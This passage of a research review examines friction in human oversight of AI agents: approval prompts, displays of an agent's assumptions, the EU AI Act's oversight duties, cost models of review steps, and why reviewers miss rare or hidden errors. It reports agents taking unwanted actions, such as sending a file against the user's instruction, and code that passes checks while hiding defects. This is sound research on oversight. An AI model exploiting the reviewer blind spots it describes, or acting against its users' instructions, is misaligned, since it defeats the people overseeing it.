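In the invoice example, the last design showed the user that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so the user still had to compare the effect with the original instruction, which appeared at the top of the screen.

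This friction mostly helped people tell harmful requests from harmless ones, unlike many other kinds. Approval of harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points between the first design and the last, while approval of harmless ones fell by 6. People took twice as long, but they spent the extra time reading something relevant to the decision.

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Linking them reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 8 points more, but the uncertainty ranges from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about 4. People decided faster with the linked version than with the plain log, which suggests that linking saved them some of the work of connecting the facts themselves. Linking did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 harmful requests of this kind with either design.

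The statements in the experiment were always correct. A real product needs software to work out the combined effect. Hossain and colleagues tested theirs, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. In the cases it missed, the user would get a reassuring prompt about a harmful action.

### Showing the choices an agent made unasked

An agent can follow the user's instructions exactly and still take the wrong action. In an example from *Agentic Path Maps*, a University of Washington study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), a teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state, which makes the tickets cheaper. The teacher checks the price against the aquarium's website, approves the purchase, and finds out at the entrance that some of the children should have paid more. Asking the teacher about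 every assumption in advance would again produce too many prompts, so the researchers propose that the agent finish its work first and then show what would have happened if it had made other choices.

They tested this on data analysis with 48 people who knew some statistics. Participants considered two questions, one of which was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Experts had worked out nine defensible analyses of each question, with results that ranged from positive to negative. Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing results they were told came from an AI. For one question they saw a single analysis with an extreme result. For the other they saw three or nine analyses in a chart that showed which choices led to which result.

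When people could see several analyses, the weight of advice they gave to an extreme result was 0.28 lower, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the range. The researchers call the higher weight people gave when they saw only that result overreliance, although all nine analyses were defensible. People who see only one result have no other result to move toward. The finding shows that a single valid answer can mislead people, not that the chart made them more sceptical of AI.

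When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 people named a specific alternative, such as another statistical model. People ended up with better estimates, but they hardly widened the range of answers they considered plausible, even though the analyses they saw disagreed about the direction of the effect.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026, Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto) presents Sidecar, a second chat window beside the main one that shows users an agent's choices while the agent is still working. Sidecar lists decisions the user's request left open, such as the formula the agent chose for how many dishes a shared dinner needs, and suggests other directions to explore. It can't itself change the agent's work, so users can think aloud in it without affecting the task.

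Sixteen employees of a technology company used an agent to build small web applications or generate videos, doing one task with Sidecar and a similar one without it. The agent took a little over a minute per request in both cases. Participants spent 35% of that time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it.

| | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Pu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choices appear | After the agent has finished | While it works |
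| Deference to the AI | Weight on an extreme result fell by 0.28 | Not measured |
| Considering alternatives | Few people named any unprompted | Rating rose from 4.0 to 6.0 out of 7 |
| Time | Review took 138 seconds longer | Wait unchanged |
| Effort | Load from the task rose by 0.67 points, and from the display by 0.41, on a 9-point scale | Mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.0 out of 7 |

Six of Sidecar's users said they had discovered unwanted decisions before the agent finished, and one saw this as a way to stop a failing run early. But when all 16 rated how much they had noticed choices they had not asked for, the increase from 5.0 to 6.0 was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Their sense of considering more alternatives is also less impressive because Sidecar supplied the alternatives. Many participants paid attention to Sidecar instead of the agent's code, so a decision that Sidecar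 failed to list might have been harder to spot than if they had not used the tool.

The choices an agent should mention depend on the user. A designer who had deliberately left the technical side to the agent found Sidecar's notes about algorithms irrelevant, and wanted to know where the fonts and spacing came from. In the University of Washington study, the experts behind the nine analyses had already worked out which choices to mention. An agent would have to recognise its own assumptions, including those that seem too ordinary to mention, like the one that made the teacher's trip go wrong.

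### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Ordinary coding and shopping agents mostly fall outside this category. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

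A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. Once these duties apply, a "Deny" button will partly meet the requirement that people can disregard the output, but a prompt that shows only a command will do little to help them interpret it. Awareness of automation bias is the easiest requirement to meet formally, because a developer can mention the bias in the manual or in an additional warning.

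## When an added step is worth its cost

An added step does some good when the AI is wrong and the user notices. When the AI is right, the step takes up time and may talk the user out of a good answer. Its average net value per item is

(1 − a) × Δc × E − a × Δf × R − k

where a is the AI's accuracy, Δc is the added share of wrong answers that people catch, and Δf is the added share of right answers that they wrongly reject. E is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, R is the loss from rejecting a right one, and k is the time and annoyance of the step itself.

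Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, and an added step makes people catch an extra 20% of the wrong ones (Δc = 0.20) but reject an extra 2% of the right ones (Δf = 0.02). Suppose also that accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one (E = R), and that the step takes no time (k = 0). If the AI is right 70% of the time, people catch 60 more errors and reject 14 more right answers. If it is right 95% of the time, they catch only 10 more errors and reject 19 more right answers, so the step does more harm than good. The step breaks even when the AI is right about 91% of the time.

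The two mistakes rarely do equal harm, though. If a wrong action deletes a client's records, while refusing a right one means a few minutes of extra work, E might be ten times R. At 95% accuracy, catching 10 errors then prevents as much harm as losing 100 right answers would cause, and the step loses only 19. The break-even accuracy rises to about 99%.

The time the step takes can reverse the result again. With E at $50 and R at $5, the step gains about 40 cents per item at 95% accuracy. For someone who values an hour at $15, that gain is lost if the step takes more than roughly a minute and a half per item.

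### Why people miss rare errors

The example assumes that people catch the same share of errors however rare the errors are, but research on visual search suggests that they don't. In these experiments, people check a series of displays for a target, such as a letter T among Ls. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a much larger share of the targets when few displays contain one, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

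Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested it on expert radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. They missed 12% of the cancers in that session, but the same cancers had gone unnoticed 30% of the time in the clinic. (The radiologists may also have been more alert in a special session, so rarity need not explain the whole difference.)

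The effect probably occurs because people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) consider drifting attention the main cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Higher stakes help only partly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets made people better at finding them, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

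Friction has rarely helped people find rare targets in visual searches. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them. It also increased false alarms, so it raised Δf as well as Δc.

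Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success with planted targets. Their 102 participants searched for a T that appeared in 10% of the displays. Mixing in 50 extra displays with a T, each followed by feedback, helped people find more of the Ts in the other displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airport security similarly projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A company could plant known mistakes in an AI's work to keep reviewers alert. But when people searched for two letters, the benefit was greater for whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Planted arithmetic mistakes might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice an invented source.

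Checking an AI's reasoning is a different task from looking for a letter, but some evidence from AI use shows a similar pattern. People stopped a far larger share of unwanted actions in Yan's study, where such actions were common, than in Anthropic's, where each tester saw only one. The two studies also differed in other ways.

In a more controlled test reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people used a coding agent for six programming tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

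People found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The samples are small. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. If the difference is real, a visible failure makes people more careful for only a short time.

### Better AI and less careful people

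People may also have good reason to check a better AI less. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either follow an AI's recommendation or make enough effort to be sure of the right decision. Suppose the recruiter would give up 15% of the value of a right decision to avoid that effort. If the AI's recommendation is 80% likely to be right, the recruiter does better to make the effort, because 1 − 0.15 is more than 0.80. Every decision is then right. If the recommendation is 90% likely to be right, the recruiter does better to follow it, and one decision in ten is wrong. The better AI therefore leaves the recruiter better off, but an employer who cares only about the decisions worse off.

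In the model, effort always leads to the right answer, which is an exaggeration. Dell'Acqua tested its prediction with 181 professional recruiters, who judged 44 job applications each. Some had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, others had one that was right about 75% of the time, and all knew how accurate theirs was. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI, but those with the worse AI spent more time on each application and made more accurate assessments than those with the better one.

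The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, but not for the decisions alone. Each group had about 40 recruiters after exclusions. The results are modest evidence that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, and stronger evidence that people put less work into checking it.

The formula shows what happens when both the number of errors and people's attention fall. Here, Δf stays at 2%, and the last column gives the value of E/R above which the step is worthwhile, ignoring time:

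| AI accuracy | Δc | Extra errors caught per 1,000 | Extra right answers rejected per 1,000 | Break-even E/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 60 | 14 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 20% | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 20% | 2 | about 20 | about 10 |
| 99% | 10% | 1 | about 20 | about 20 |

E may rise too. People give a more accurate AI larger jobs, and the mistakes that remain may be the ones that look most convincing. A reviewer of a very good AI could therefore spend nearly all their time confirming right answers and still miss the one error that mattered. (Inattentive people may also reject fewer right answers, which would make the last row less bleak.)

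The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* suggests that companies should respond to Dell'Acqua's findings by having AI signal uncertainty in borderline cases, rather than by using worse AI. More generally, designers can add a step only where it is likely to help.

### Choosing when to interrupt

To decide whether a step is worth adding to a particular item, software needs to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong, how serious each mistake would be, and how the step would affect this user's judgment. *When Direct Manipulation Becomes a Guess* (2026) proposes that friction should increase with uncertainty, the consequences of an action, and the difficulty of undoing it. The rule is sensible, but the paper presents it as a starting point for debate and doesn't test it.

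Stakes are often the easiest of these to recognise. Software can detect that an agent is about to delete a folder or spend $2,000, even if the model hasn't detected its own mistake. But software can't always predict the consequences of an ordinary action. A wrong date in an email may be harmless or may lose the sender a contract.

A trigger based on the AI's uncertainty works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. How well it does this can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but only 29.6% of the second's. A plausible explanation is that the second system was better at identifying its own mistakes.

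An uninformative signal can still influence people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the specifications. Some participants saw whether the two assessments agreed. The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was unrelated to accuracy. People who saw the assessments agree still followed the AI more, while seeing them disagree made no difference. A designer who added this display to make users pause when the assessments disagreed would have increased their reliance on the AI overall.

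### Adapting to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tried a trigger based on the user instead of the AI. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

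These ratings predicted what people did on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the AI add reasons why its answer might be wrong, but only when a user's trust was above 8. This reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% across the three settings they tested. Giving reasons in support of the answer only when trust was below 5 reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%. The same explanations helped less when people saw them every time, and in one setting high-trust users who always saw reasons against the answer did worse than those who saw no explanations. This is fairly direct evidence for adding friction selectively.

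Making people pause for 10 seconds after the advice appeared also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a message for 10 seconds before the advice, saying that the AI was "thinking", did not reduce underreliance. People seem to have benefited from having time to consider an answer, but not from being shown that the AI was working on one.

Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the experiment with a real language model, a small one from 2024, and 60 people. The following figures cover only problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

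| User's trust | Measure | No added explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | Overreliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 | Underreliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 or below 5 | Correct final answers | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large improvements, but the experiments suited adaptive steps unusually well. The simulated AI was wrong on about a third of the problems, so there were many errors to catch. People learned after every problem whether the AI had been right, which rarely happens in ordinary use. They also told the software how much they trusted it.

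Software that had to guess people's trust would do much worse. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods of guessing it, based on things such as how often the AI had recently been right. On a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score, none scored above 0.5 at detecting high or low trust. An added step triggered by such guesses would often interrupt the wrong people.

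Even a perfect measure of trust would not be enough to decide when to add a step, because high trust is a problem only if the AI is not reliable enough to justify it. Someone who rates their trust at 9 out of 10 might benefit from a warning if the AI is right 70% of the time, but the same rating may be well calibrated if the AI is right 99% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future triggers compare trust with the AI's reliability.

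What the user does can determine when an added step ends, as well as when it starts. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compares two designs. One unlocks the AI once people have engaged with the task, and the other unlocks it after a delay of similar length, whatever they do. Because the delays are similar, extra time alone can't explain any advantage of the first design.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

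If an added step is triggered by the AI's low confidence, it will miss the errors the AI makes with high confidence. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how this could happen in medicine. A usually reliable system confidently predicts a low risk of cancer for a kind of case that was not in its training data, and a busy clinician stops considering alternatives. If the software normally asks for a second look when its confidence is low, the clinician may take the lack of a request as reassurance.

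Making the trigger more sensitive won't help with errors that the AI cannot recognise. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food-aid programme. An AI flags cases that may contain payment errors, and people correct them. The simulation counts how many jurisdictions would reach a target for reducing errors:

| Share of detectable errors that the AI flags | Review of flagged cases only | Ordinary review of other cases too |
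|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 jurisdictions | 25 jurisdictions |
| 100% | 21 jurisdictions | 27 jurisdictions |

Even an AI that flagged every error it could detect would help fewer jurisdictions reach the target than a much weaker AI combined with ordinary review. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions about which errors an AI can detect, but any selective step has the same problem.

Designers can therefore add some checks that don't depend on the AI's confidence. They can require approval for high-stakes actions and have reviewers check a random sample of everything else. Sampling prevents few errors by itself. If 900 unflagged answers contain 20 mistakes, checking 90 of them will find about two. But over time, it shows how often the AI is wrong when its confidence is high, which designers need to know to set the trigger.

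### Users who leave, and users who work around the step

The experiments usually measure how long a step takes and how annoying people find it, but rarely whether people would keep using a tool that included it. Participants can't normally switch to another product halfway through. Buell and Norton's experiment with competing travel sites came closest to offering that choice, and most people in it preferred the instant site to one that showed only a progress bar. In ordinary chatbot use, long waits also led people to ask somewhat fewer follow-up questions.

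Losing users can cancel out the benefit of an added step. Suppose people accept 40 errors per 1,000 answers from a chatbot, and an added step reduces this to 30. Some users leave for a faster but less accurate rival and accept 60 errors per 1,000 answers there. If more than a third of users leave, the original group as a whole accepts more errors than before, although a study of only those who stayed would show an improvement.

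Others keep using the tool but bypass the step. Chen and Gero found during development that people could easily get round a minimum prompt length, so they made the software reject prompts that repeated the same sentence. A workaround reduces Δc to zero for the people who use it, while everyone who follows the rules still incurs k. It can also mislead a manager who sees that every answer has passed through the required step.

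Even among people who cooperate, the burden is uneven. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who used AI to develop ideas, some described friction as "liberating" and "like a game", while others felt only that it slowed them down. Ability also matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. The advanced and beginner groups had only six or seven people each, but the pattern makes sense. A compulsory review would take everyone's time and would help beginners least, although they are the most likely to need help.

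A step that is a slight nuisance to most users may make the tool unusable for a few, and an average value of k doesn't show this. For example, someone with the use of only one hand could not have read the AI's text in Chen and Gero's four-key design. *When Direct Manipulation Becomes a Guess* recommends an accessible alternative for every cue.

A step can also become faster without becoming more effective. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The time saved is a benefit, though the extra confidence could do harm if it leads people to skip other checks.

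### Why firms remove steps and why they add them

A company that sells an AI tool has a reason to remove some added steps that would be worth keeping. An irritating step may lose the company a subscription, whereas the user often bears most of the loss from acting on a wrong answer. An employee whose manager counts output also has little reason to slow down and check it. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes "tokenmaxxing", in which incentives at work push people to use AI as much as possible, whether or not it improves the results.

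Legal liability can encourage companies to add steps that don't help users. Srinivasan and Thomason note that a company whose AI advises clinicians may worry more about overreliance than underreliance, because it could be liable for the resulting harm. Such a company might add warnings that discourage clinicians from following good advice, since most of the resulting harm would fall on others. It might also benefit from a confirmation prompt that nobody reads, if the user's approval helps shift the blame.

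Removing a step can also benefit both the company and its users if an automated check, such as Anthropic's auto mode, replaces most permission prompts and blocks more dangerous commands than users would.
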